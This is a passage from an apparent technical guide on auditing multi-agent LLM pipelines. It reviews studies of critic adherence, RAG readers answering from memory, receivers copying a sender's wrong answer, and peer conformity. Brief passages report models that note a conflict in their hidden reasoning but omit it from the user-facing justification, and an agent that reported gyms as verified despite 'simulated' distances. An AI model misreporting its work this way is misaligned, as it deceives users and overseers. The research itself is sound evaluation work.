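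Kim and colleagues tested the effect of a stronger critic on 1,000 writing tasks. They kept the draft and the solver fixed and replaced a small critic with a larger one from the same model family. A judge model then rated, on a ten-point scale, how good the critique was and how well the revision carried it out.

| Solver | Change of critic | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain in writing quality |
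|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8B to 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B to 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

The larger critics wrote better critiques in every comparison, but the two smaller Qwen solvers followed these less closely than the smaller critics' critiques, and the other solvers' adherence hardly changed. Switching to a larger solver had a much greater effect, raising adherence by 1.0 to 1.8 points with the same draft and critique.

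In one example, the better critique was harder to follow. The solver, Qwen3-8B, had written a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. The smaller critic suggested adding a former rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the solver made most of these changes. The larger critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the solver adopted only isolated parts, and adherence was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's. The researchers chose this case because it fitted the pattern, and the average drop in adherence was far smaller.

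The drafts improved slightly more with the larger critics, even for the two solvers that followed those critics less closely. The adherence score depends partly on how completely the solver adopts the critique, so a critic that asks for more changes can lower the score even if the solver makes as many changes as before. An auditor comparing critics should therefore count the changes requested as well as the share that the solver makes.

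Kim and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for one solver, Qwen3-8B. They rewarded the critic when its critique identified a real weakness, the solver followed the critique, and the weak point improved. This critic raised the solver's writing score by 2.78 points in a single revision, compared with 1.49 for a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. A critic rewarded only for the quality of its critiques, regardless of what the solver did with them, raised the score by 1.90.

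## Retrieved evidence: does the reader use it or answer from memory?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the agent that receives the retrieved passages is called the reader. Unlike a critique, these passages don't indicate that something is wrong, so the reader has to work out whether they should change its answer. The reply often doesn't show whether they did. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A reader that answers that it doesn't may have spotted the error, or it may have ignored the passage and answered from memory.

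### Planting a contradiction

To separate the two sources, an auditor applies the edit test to the retriever's message:

1. Ask the reader a question several times without documents, and keep the question if the reader reliably gets it right.
2. Give the reader a passage that supports a different answer.
3. Count the replies that give the remembered answer, the passage's answer, or neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradictions by swapping names. They took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. A reader that still answered "Germany" was relying on what it had learned in training. If *p*ₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer and *p*ₛ the share that give the substitute, then

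memorisation ratio = *p*ₒ ÷ (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

The ratio leaves out replies that give neither the original answer nor the substitute, and such replies were common in this study. One reader, whose altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", answered "the oiled bird". If 20 replies in 100 give the original, 50 the substitute and 30 something else, the ratio is 29%, although the reader answered from memory in only 20% of replies.

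As in any edit test, the altered passage must support only one answer. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44.7% of questions correctly without documents and 63.0% with passages that the researchers had altered to mislead it. Many of those passages probably still contained enough true information to lead to the right answer. An auditor would be badly wrong to treat 63% as the share of replies in which the model did not follow the passage.

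### Questions the reader cannot answer alone

Including questions that a reader can't answer from memory makes it look more compliant than it is, because it has no remembered answer that could override the passage. Suppose that two readers each stick to memory on half the questions they can answer that way and follow the passage on all the others. If one can answer 80 of 100 questions from memory and the other can answer 40, the first sticks to memory on 40% of all the questions and the second on 20%. The second reader's rate is lower only because it can answer fewer questions from memory.

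*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) shows the size of this effect in a real model. One experiment reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer and then gave it a false sentence. Llama adopted the false answer in 70.0% of cases. The rate was 83.0% for questions it had got wrong without help and 56.6% for those it had got right. Llama therefore did not follow the sentence on 43% of the questions it knew, compared with 30% of all questions. The difference was under 5 points for the other four models, most of which followed nearly every sentence.

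A low memorisation ratio is ambiguous for the same reason. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio may include questions whose original answer the model never knew. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, which shows that the model could read the answer but not that it remembered it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used a stricter screen in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They kept a question only if every model in the study answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without documents, which left only 86 of 142 suitable questions.

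Screening for correct answers removes questions on which the reader is confidently wrong. The refund writer's "30 days" is one such error, and correcting errors like it is a large part of a retriever's purpose. To include them, an auditor can keep every question to which the reader gives a stable answer, and report the right and wrong answers separately. Questions to which the reader gives no stable answer can still be used to test whether it can find an answer in a passage.

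### Why published rates disagree

Jeripity Venkata begins with two rates that seem incompatible. He reports that Longpre and colleagues found that models answered from memory about 47% of the time, and that a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues found that models followed fluent counter-evidence about 96% of the time.

Longpre and colleagues reported in 2021 that readers went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and up to 75% after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Much of what the readers remembered came from that training. In one comparison, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions the reader had trained on, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in its training set. These figures are not a good guide to how a current chat model treats a document it has just received.

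Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model sees only a document. In the second, it has already given its own answer when the document arrives. In the third, the task tells it which source to use. He tested all three with questions about subjects such as films and their directors, each paired with one sentence stating a false answer. The table gives the share of replies that adopted the false answer:

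| Model | Right without documents | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 63% |

The last column covers 100 questions and the others about 450. The paper's own rates for that column differ, ranging from 6% to 71%, apparently because they exclude replies that gave neither answer. About half of Gemini's replies gave neither. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time.

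In four of the models, the instruction had the largest effect. Gemini adopted nearly every false answer even after stating its own, but it resisted most of them when told to. Testing only the first situation could have suggested that it was unable to resist a document. DeepSeek was the exception, since giving its own answer first reduced its follow rate more than the instruction did. Even then it seldom defended that answer, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither its own answer nor the false one.

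After the models had given their own answers, they resisted false answers more when the subject was well known. GPT-5.5 adopted 94.6% of false answers about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% for the famous ones.) The difference may partly be because the models already knew more of the famous answers, since the rates include questions they had got wrong unaided and the main analysis doesn't correct for that.

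Another problem is that the prompt for the second situation included the words "New source disagrees", which the first prompt lacked. The extra resistance may come partly from that warning, not only from the model having already committed to an answer. In a pipeline, the second situation arises when an agent drafts an answer before it searches.

### Quality, number and agreement of passages

The same framework also includes the quality and number of passages as factors, but Jeripity Venkata bases this on earlier studies and did not vary either one. Swapping a name can leave a passage that no longer makes sense. Human graders judged 84% of Longpre and colleagues' ordinary swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name or place, readers kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar kinds of question. This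 is sensible, because a name such as "the United Nations" cannot answer a question that asks for a year.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models most often resisted the passages of FaithEval, an older benchmark with obviously false claims. They usually adopted the false answer on the other sets, especially in psychology, where the researchers had turned plausible wrong exam answers into encyclopedia-style articles. These models had passed the 80% screen, so lack of knowledge can't explain the result.

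Only about a third of the replies mentioned that the passage conflicted with what the model knew. These replies were much more likely to keep the right answer, though some still adopted the false one. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the justification that a user would see. In a separate experiment with practical writing tasks, nearly all replies flagged the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but only about 25% did when the documents were most plausible and a person would find the errors hardest to catch.

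*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) provides the main evidence on the number of passages. Readers trained with many passages per question had memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA. This may be because a large amount of evidence outweighs memory, or because the readers had learned to rely on their retriever. Longpre and colleagues found that readers relied more on memory when they had trained with a worse retriever, whose passages often lacked the answer.

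Passages can also contradict each other. According to the earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews, models then tend to use the passage that agrees with their memory. A reader that receives both a current policy and an outdated one may therefore be more likely to keep its old answer.

### Measuring confidence instead of counting answers

Counting answers reveals nothing about a passage's influence when the reader is right both with and without it. Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, instead measures how much a correct passage raises the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. For an answer of *k* tokens, the model's uncertainty is

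*S* = −(1/*k*) × Σ log *P*(token *i*)

where each probability depends on the question, any passage and the earlier tokens of the answer. Or calculates *S* without the passage and again with it. The normalised context utilisation, or NCU, is the share of the original uncertainty that the passage removes:

NCU = (*S*without − *S*with) ÷ *S*without

Or limits the result to between 0 and 1, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

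Suppose a passage raises the average probability of each token in the right answer from 0.20 to 0.90. Uncertainty falls from 1.61 to 0.11, and the NCU is 0.93. If the model already knew the answer and the passage raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the NCU is 0.51. Both replies could get the same score if only correct answers were counted.

Using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, Or tested GPT-4o mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5, allowing at most five tokens per answer and no written reasoning. To measure what the paper calls prior dominance, Or also used a program to replace the true answer in each passage with an invented name.

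| Model | Right without passage | Right with true passage | Kept original answer against false passage | NCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 95.9% | 34.9% | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.9% | 92.3% | 33.1% | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.9% | 91.8% | 42.5% | 0.868 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.0% | 90.1% | 47.1% | 0.777 |

Or concludes that larger models and the commercial model override evidence more often. But the paper doesn't mention filtering out questions the models could already answer, and GPT-4o mini could answer the most. A rough correction is to divide each model's override rate by the share of questions it answered correctly on its own. The corrected rate is about 65% for the two smaller models and 76% for both Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini. The gap between smaller and larger models therefore remains, but the gap between Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini disappears.

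The override rates are probably too high. A model appears to count as keeping its original answer whenever that answer averages more than 5% probability per token, even if the model would have written the false answer. This may help explain why GPT-4o mini seems to override nearly half the passages despite an instruction to answer strictly from them, while the newer models in Jeripity Venkata's test almost always obeyed a similar instruction. GPT-4o mini's age and the invented names may also contribute to the difference.

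NCU is also unstable when a model is nearly certain before it sees the passage, because the denominator is then close to zero. When scores were not limited to the range 0 to 1, GPT-4o mini's average was −7,779. An auditor should therefore report the two uncertainties alongside the ratio. The method works only with models whose providers reveal token probabilities.

### When retrieval costs a right answer

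Retrieval can also make a reader give up an answer it would have got right. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, measured this with eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions, each of which required between one and four linked facts. The models answered first from memory and then with a system that let them search up to five times. The researchers define

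suppression rate = questions right from memory but wrong with retrieval ÷ questions right from memory

When the models could search, they lost an average of 6.7% of the answers they had gotten right from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. These losses were small compared with the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 of its roughly 475 correct answers from memory, but its total number of correct answers rose to about 1,040.

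Misleading passages account for only part of the 6.7%. Some answers from memory may have been lucky guesses that the model wouldn't have repeated on a second attempt, and the study doesn't report a rerun without documents to measure this. The system also told the model to write its final answer strictly from the retrieved passages, so a model that remembered the answer but hadn't found it in a search was following instructions if it didn't give it.

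Readers can also fail to use evidence without falling back on memory. When Astaraki and colleagues supplied every paragraph needed for the answer, average accuracy was only 69.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1% when the prompt told it to reason step by step over the same paragraphs, so many of its errors must have come from difficulty combining the facts rather than from relying on memory.

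### Evidence in the form of a graph

Some retrievers send facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested how six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used such facts to answer 125 questions. It scored replies by F1, which measures how closely the words of a reply match the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

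| Facts supplied | Told to use only the facts | Free to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Graph for this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Graph for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The two scores in the top row are not comparable because the scoring program parsed the two reply formats differently. Changing how it parsed them reversed which prompt scored higher.

The graph for another question was irrelevant, so it didn't give the models a competing answer. With that graph and permission to use their own knowledge, models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on those they couldn't. Nearly all of the overall score of 0.231 therefore came from memory. Models couldn't rely on memory for questions about a company's private database, since they would never have seen its contents in training.

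The average score was 0.068 lower with the wrong graph than with no facts, so the wrong graph seems to have slightly suppressed the models' recall. However, the prompts for the two conditions also differed, and the effect varied by model. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the wrong graph than with no facts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost all of their score.

Canedo retracted an earlier result because of a similar mismatch. It had suggested that graphs lowered scores on questions needing three or four steps, with a loss of 0.338 at four. But the models with a graph were instructed to use only the supplied facts, while the models without one could answer from memory. When both groups had the strict instruction, the graph raised the score by 0.268 at three steps and by 0.147 at four, though the gain at four was statistically uncertain. An auditor therefore needs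 two runs without documents. One should let the reader answer freely, to measure what it can answer from memory, and the other should keep the pipeline's exact instructions, as a baseline for measuring what the documents add.

Missing facts hurt scores far more than irrelevant ones did. In a test with four of the models, Canedo kept the triples that led to the answer and replaced all the others with facts about unrelated subjects. The score changed by only 0.003. On the harder of the two question sets, 16 of the 43 graphs contained the full answer, and models scored 0.270 with the graph but 0.427 from memory.

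The notation mattered mainly for questions that needed a single fact. Five of the seven notations gave each relation a readable name, and their scores on those questions differed by at most 0.021. The other two used only database codes, such as "P166" for "award received", and including them widened the range to 0.234. The codes are the likely cause, but Canedo did not test this by adding readable names to those two notations.

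## When the receiver gives up a right answer for a wrong message

A reader that answers from memory can check a misleading passage only against what it learned in training. Many receivers in pipelines can also check a message against the policy page or the database. Gong and colleagues, whose edit test on separate agents came up earlier, measured how often such receivers still give up a right answer for a wrong message.

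### What a message is worth

The researchers varied whether the receiver had its own evidence and whether it saw the other agent's draft answer or a neutral placeholder. They used 750 questions from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require linking facts from several passages. GPT-4o mini wrote the drafts. The five receivers were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus, so there were 25 pairings of receiver and benchmark.

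The value of a message is

*V* = accuracy with the message − accuracy without it

*V* can't be negative for a receiver that makes the best use of what it reads, because it could always ignore the messages and be as accurate as it is without them. Suppose the refund writer is right 80% of the time from the policy page alone and 75% of the time when it also gets the record. It would have done better to ignore every record, so either it can't ignore them or it fails to detect that they lower its accuracy.

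This reasoning applies to averages, not to single questions. If the sender is right more often than the receiver, even an ideal receiver will usually defer to it, and will sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one. A few lost answers therefore don't prove that the receiver is at fault, but a negative *V* over a whole benchmark does. The fault may be that the receiver doesn't know how far to trust the sender, since Gong and colleagues' receivers had no record of the sender's reliability.

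Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, split the value into two parts:

*V* = gain − tax

The gain is how much the message improves the decisions of the best possible receiver with the same limits as the actual one. It is never below zero, on the assumption that the best receiver can ignore the message. The tax is how much the message widens the gap between the actual receiver and the best one, and it is negative if the gap narrows. In tests on ContextBench, where Qwen3.5-9B needed information about a codebase, messages raised the accuracy of its next step from 63% to 78%. On ToolSandbox, where it already did well alone, they lowered its accuracy from 89% to 65%, though over only 72 steps. GPT-5.4's accuracy on ToolSandbox rose from 65% to 99% with messages from another copy of itself. The tax therefore depends on the receiver and its set-up as well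 as on the task.

### How many right answers the receivers lost

Gong and colleagues counted a receiver as able to answer a question alone if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs with evidence and no message. The table pools the five receivers, and its values are averages in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Drafts with a wrong answer | *V* without evidence | *V* with evidence | Right answers lost |
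|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | +22.4 | −6.4 | 93 of 386 (24%) |
| HotpotQA | 50% | +26.2 | −5.3 | 83 of 859 (10%) |
| LBMusique | 44% | +24.9 | −0.7 | 69 of 503 (14%) |
| DROP | 18% | +70.7 | +10.1 | 23 of 483 (5%) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13% | +25.8 | +3.5 | 29 of 436 (7%) |

In total, the receivers lost 297 of the 2,667 answers they had gotten right on their own (11.1%). The worst result was Kimi's on BIRD, where it lost 24 of 75 (32%).

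The drafts were very useful to receivers without evidence. For receivers with evidence, the drafts' average value was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +3.3. These receivers did use the drafts, but the help and harm nearly cancelled out. On the four benchmarks other than DROP, they corrected 202 of 966 wrong answers after seeing the drafts and gave up 274 of 2,184 right ones. Without DROP, the average value would be about −2.7 points.

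The balance of gains and losses differed a lot between receivers. On the same four benchmarks, GPT-4o mini gained 74 answers and lost 43, while Kimi gained 27 and lost 76. GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus also lost far more than they gained. These three could answer the most questions alone, so a weak sender's drafts could seldom help them, and they would have done better to disregard most of those drafts. GPT-4o mini's *V* on HotpotQA rose from −5.7 to +2.3 when the drafts came from GPT-5.4, a better sender, instead of another copy of itself. A developer therefore can't assume that the near-zero average for these pairings holds for another pipeline.

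### Copying the sender's mistake

Gong and colleagues audited 82 lost answers from HotpotQA and LBMusique. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver's final answer matched the sender's specific wrong answer. This is called substitution, because the receiver replaces an answer it would have got right with the sender's error. If the message had only confused the receiver into making random errors, they would have matched the sender's far less often, perhaps 20% of the time if each question had only five plausible wrong answers.

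In the 21 pairings where the researchers could check each draft, the sender was right in 29 of the 279 losses, so those 29 don't fit the definition. The audit left out BIRD, where losses were most common.

The edit test that reversed the draft's conclusion gives stronger evidence that receivers follow the draft. These are the results on HotpotQA:

| Original draft | Accuracy with no draft | With the original draft | With its conclusion reversed |
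|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |

The receiver did 34 points worse with a reversed version of a right draft than with no draft. Better arguments may explain part of this effect, because Qwen3.7-max, a much stronger model than the sender, wrote the reversed drafts and kept only 60% to 73% of the original wording.

The smaller edit, which changed only the answer line and one sentence, avoids this problem. On LBMusique, GPT-4o mini gave up 12 of its 48 right answers after this edit and DeepSeek gave up 13 of 51, but Kimi gave up only 3 of 49. On BIRD, the three receivers together gave up only one of 113. Kimi gave up none of its right answers on BIRD, although it had lost a third of them to the sender's natural mistakes. A changed conclusion alone can mislead some receivers, while others seem to follow a wrong answer mainly when the reasoning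 supports it.

### Four other explanations

Perhaps the receivers were deferring to a teammate. To test this, Gong and colleagues presented the same wrong drafts as the work of a teammate, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source at all. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini lost 17, 16 and 18 of 64 right answers under these labels, compared with one when it saw no draft. DeepSeek lost 10, 8 and 10 of 64, and one without a draft. None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. Kimi lost too few answers to settle the matter, and so did all the receivers on LBMusique. (Adding an instruction to put the evidence first made no significant difference either.)

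The draft might also have an advantage because the receiver reads it before forming a view. To test this, the researchers recorded receivers' answers from the evidence before showing them the draft. The receivers still gave up right answers for wrong drafts on all four question-answering benchmarks. An agent in a pipeline can therefore still give up a right answer even if it does its own work before reading another agent's.

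The earlier comparison on BIRD, with equal numbers of calls, and a larger one on HotpotQA are both evidence that a second look alone doesn't explain why models change their answers. In the HotpotQA comparison, both branches went through the same review step, but only one contained the draft. When the draft was wrong, GPT-4o mini answered 34 questions correctly only without it and 5 only with it. For DeepSeek, the counts were 9 and 0. For Kimi, they were 4 and 0, a difference in the same direction that could be due to chance.

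The last possibility is that the drafts changed how receivers phrased their answers, so the scoring program marked correct answers wrong. Extracting the yes or no from longer replies reduced the measured losses but didn't eliminate them. In the label experiment, 49 of 51 lost answers matched the sender's error, 45 of them word for word, and none was a yes or no. BIRD avoids the problem because the scoring program runs the query and compares the results.

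### Citing the evidence and then ignoring it

In the main experiment, the HotpotQA prompt told receivers to output only a short phrase, which left them no room to work through a disagreement. Letting them reason step by step did not reliably help. For HotpotQA, the paper's main text reports that two of four models improved slightly and two got worse, but its appendix reports that three barely changed and GPT-5.4 gave up 32% of its right answers, up from 15%. On LBMusique, Kimi gave up its right answer on 14 of 15 eligible questions without step-by-step reasoning and on 10 of 18 with it, while GPT-4o mini gave up all nine of its right answers either way.

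Step-by-step reasoning worked much better against errors that researchers had planted. On HotpotQA, it cut DeepSeek's loss rate for these errors from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. One plausible reason is that a sender's natural mistake is often a tempting misreading of the passages, which a second model may also make, whereas a planted error conflicts with the text more obviously. An auditor who tests a pipeline only with planted errors could therefore greatly overestimate how well reasoning protects it.

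The researchers also read the reasoning behind 112 lost answers. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mostly wrote none, although the prompt asked for it. DeepSeek and Kimi cited the relevant evidence in nearly every case and still gave the sender's answer. Asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the US, DeepSeek wrote down from the evidence that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, remarked that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and chose Wang "for consistency". On a question about when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, it quoted a league win in 2005 and left out a cup win in 2010, although it had given the 2010 date when working alone.

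For 59 of 60 traces from these two models, two annotators agreed on whether the receiver had used the evidence. They did not reliably agree on whether it had noticed a conflict and deferred to the message, or had made up a justification. The reasons a model writes down may also be wrong. DeepSeek wrote that it was following its teammate, but removing the word "teammate" in the label experiment made no difference.

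The same failure occurs in longer agent runs, though there the agents more often said nothing about the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined faulty runs and found 68 in which the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

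Gong and colleagues can't tell whether the draft displaces the receiver's own conclusion or outweighs it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for the original premise inside models that had given in to a majority. In Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B, the signal was about 0.4 times as strong as in models whose peers had agreed with them, but in Llama it was only 0.06 times as strong. The paper treats these ratios as an observation rather than a finding because they compare different sets of questions. The ratios suggest that whether the receiver's conclusion is displaced or outweighed may vary by model.

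### Limits of the experiment

The rate of 11.1% could be higher or lower in a working pipeline. The receivers had ideal evidence, such as the exact paragraphs that contained the answer or the full description of a database, but real retrievers miss things. A receiver with incomplete evidence has more reason to defer to the message, so it may copy more errors, but it also has fewer right answers to give up.

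The tasks had short answers that a program could check. When the output is a judgement on a scale, the receiver can settle between the sender's judgement and its own. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), agents passed on a stance on a case, and in 366 handoffs that stance differed from what the receiver would have concluded from the evidence alone. The receiver changed the stance in 42% of these handoffs and returned exactly to its own judgement in 22%. Receivers repeated the sender's stance 53% of the time when they ran on a different model from the sender, and 76% of the time when they ran on the same one.

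Apart from a small pilot, Gong and colleagues also studied only a single handoff from one sender, but in many systems an agent reads answers from several others at once.

### When several peers agree on a wrong answer

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw answers from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and then answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

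| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the model abandoned | 15.6% | 62.9% (all peers wrong) |
| Wrong answers the model corrected | 32.7% | 51.5% (all peers right) |

Wrong peers added 47 points of harm and right peers added 19 points of help, which is the basis for the paper's title. But the right answer already had the most votes in the baseline, which lowered the first figure in the table and raised the second. The difference between the unanimous groups is much smaller, 62.9% against 51.5%. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may come from difficulty, since the questions a model gets wrong at first are usually harder.

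The averages also obscure opposite behavior in individual models. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group nearly every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones. Neither model distinguished good advice from bad. When Li and colleagues let models read each other's full reasoning, right messages had a larger effect than wrong ones, so messages that contain only an answer may be especially bad at correcting errors.

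Calling one of the mixed peers a "team leader" or something similar raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. A label may have more influence when the message contains no argument. The drafts in Gong and colleagues' test did contain arguments. Qu and colleagues also found that models moved further towards the labelled peers' answer, right or wrong, as the number of labels rose from one to five. That result is harder to interpret because each extra label also added a vote for the answer.

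A single peer is enough to do damage. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models, with these losses of right answers:

| Wrong peers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Four, unanimous | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

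When models with four peers gave up a right answer, they switched to the peers' answer 84% to 89% of the time, close to the 94% in Gong and colleagues' audit. Some of the right answers had been lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But even when a model had kept its right answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers led it to give up that answer 14.7% of the time on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. A model's size did not predict how often it gave up right answers, but its ability to check the answer mattered. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, models did so far more often where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.92).

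That may explain why step-by-step reasoning has such uneven effects. In mathematics and other subjects where a model can derive the answer, Hussain and Nielbo's models kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more right corrections when they reasoned first. Reasoning improved neither result in subjects that depend on recall. For the small models that Qu and colleagues tested, reasoning reduced the harm done by peers that all gave the same wrong answer from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept right answers.

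All these models are well behind the best of December 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on choosing a word to fill a blank. When one peer chose a word that the model sometimes picked on its own, the model's use of that word rose by 22 points on average. With ten peers, it rose by 49 points. Even ten peers caused almost no shift toward words far in meaning from the model's own choice. Several words can fit such a blank, so the experiment measures influence, not how often models give up right answers. But it suggests that newer models easily reject absurd messages and remain open to plausible ones, and a competent sender's mistakes tend to be plausible.

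### Wrong answers with useful steps

A message with a wrong answer can still help the receiver. Gong and colleagues used Kimi as the sender on LBMusique, where 87 of its drafts were wrong. These drafts lowered the receiver's accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions it could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. Kimi had often found the right facts and then drawn the wrong conclusion. In 86% of the cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared in its reasoning.

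In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied such messages directly. Five agents each sent an answer with reasoning to a sixth, the integrator, which gave the final answer. They measured the value of a message as the integrator's chance of being right with all five messages minus its chance without that message. This applies the same idea as *V* to a single message among several.

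In one problem about rolling metal, all five messages gave wrong answers. One of them contained a formula that gives the right result, 7.00 mm, but stated its answer as 1.73 mm. The integrator was right in 13 of 40 runs with all five messages. Removing the one with the formula lowered this to 0 of 20, while removing a different message raised it to 19 of 20.

To test whether such cases were luck, the researchers took 73 wrong messages that had seemed to help Gemma 4 31B and ran each of them 20 more times. The benefit was confirmed for 34, whereas they estimated that chance alone would produce at most 11 to 21 confirmations, depending on the method. The effects averaged about a third of their original size, as one would expect after selecting the most striking cases. Replacing helpful wrong messages with neutral text of the same length lowered accuracy by 20 points, so length did not explain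 the benefit.

The finding may not extend far beyond this set-up. With gpt-oss-120b, only 3 of 23 messages passed a similar test. The Gemma result no longer cleared the strictest threshold when SciBench, one of the five benchmarks, was left out. The agents also had to state their answers before their reasoning, which made wrong answers more common. On problems Gemma could solve alone, 52.0% of its proposals were wrong in that format, compared with 32.5% when it reasoned first. The researchers did not measure how useful the messages were when the agents reasoned first.

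Unfinished work can be useful in the same way. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) revisited 198 mathematics problems on which a first attempt had failed. With the same answer options, keeping the draft from that attempt changed 39 answers from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong.

Knowing whether a message is right is therefore not enough to predict its effect on the receiver. Yang and colleagues tried several ways to identify the useful wrong messages in advance, including a trained selector and a language model judge, but none worked reliably. They did separate the useful messages from the rest by running the integrator repeatedly with and without each message and scoring the results, but this method requires already knowing the right answer.

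## Message format and errors across several handoffs

Most of the experiments so far involved a single handoff. In a longer chain, each agent's output becomes the next agent's message, so an error can affect agents several handoffs later. Each later agent can also correct the error or add one of its own.

### A two-rate model of a chain

Suppose that one fact, such as the refund window, passes along a chain of agents. At each handoff, the receiver corrects a wrong version with probability *c* and turns a right version into a wrong one with probability *i*. If *e*ₙ is the chance that the fact is wrong after *n* handoffs, then

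*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *c*) × *e*ₙ + *i* × (1 − *e*ₙ)

As an invented example, let 10% of records start out wrong, with *c* = 0.2 and *i* = 0.05. After one handoff, 8% of records are still wrong (10% × 0.8) and another 4.5% have become wrong (90% × 0.05), for a total of 12.5%. After the second handoff the total is 14.4%. It stops rising when new errors exactly replace the corrected ones, which happens at

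*i* ÷ (*c* + *i*) = 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 20%

The gap between the current error rate and this level shrinks by a factor of 1 − *c* − *i*, here 0.75, at every handoff. A chain that starts above the level therefore improves:

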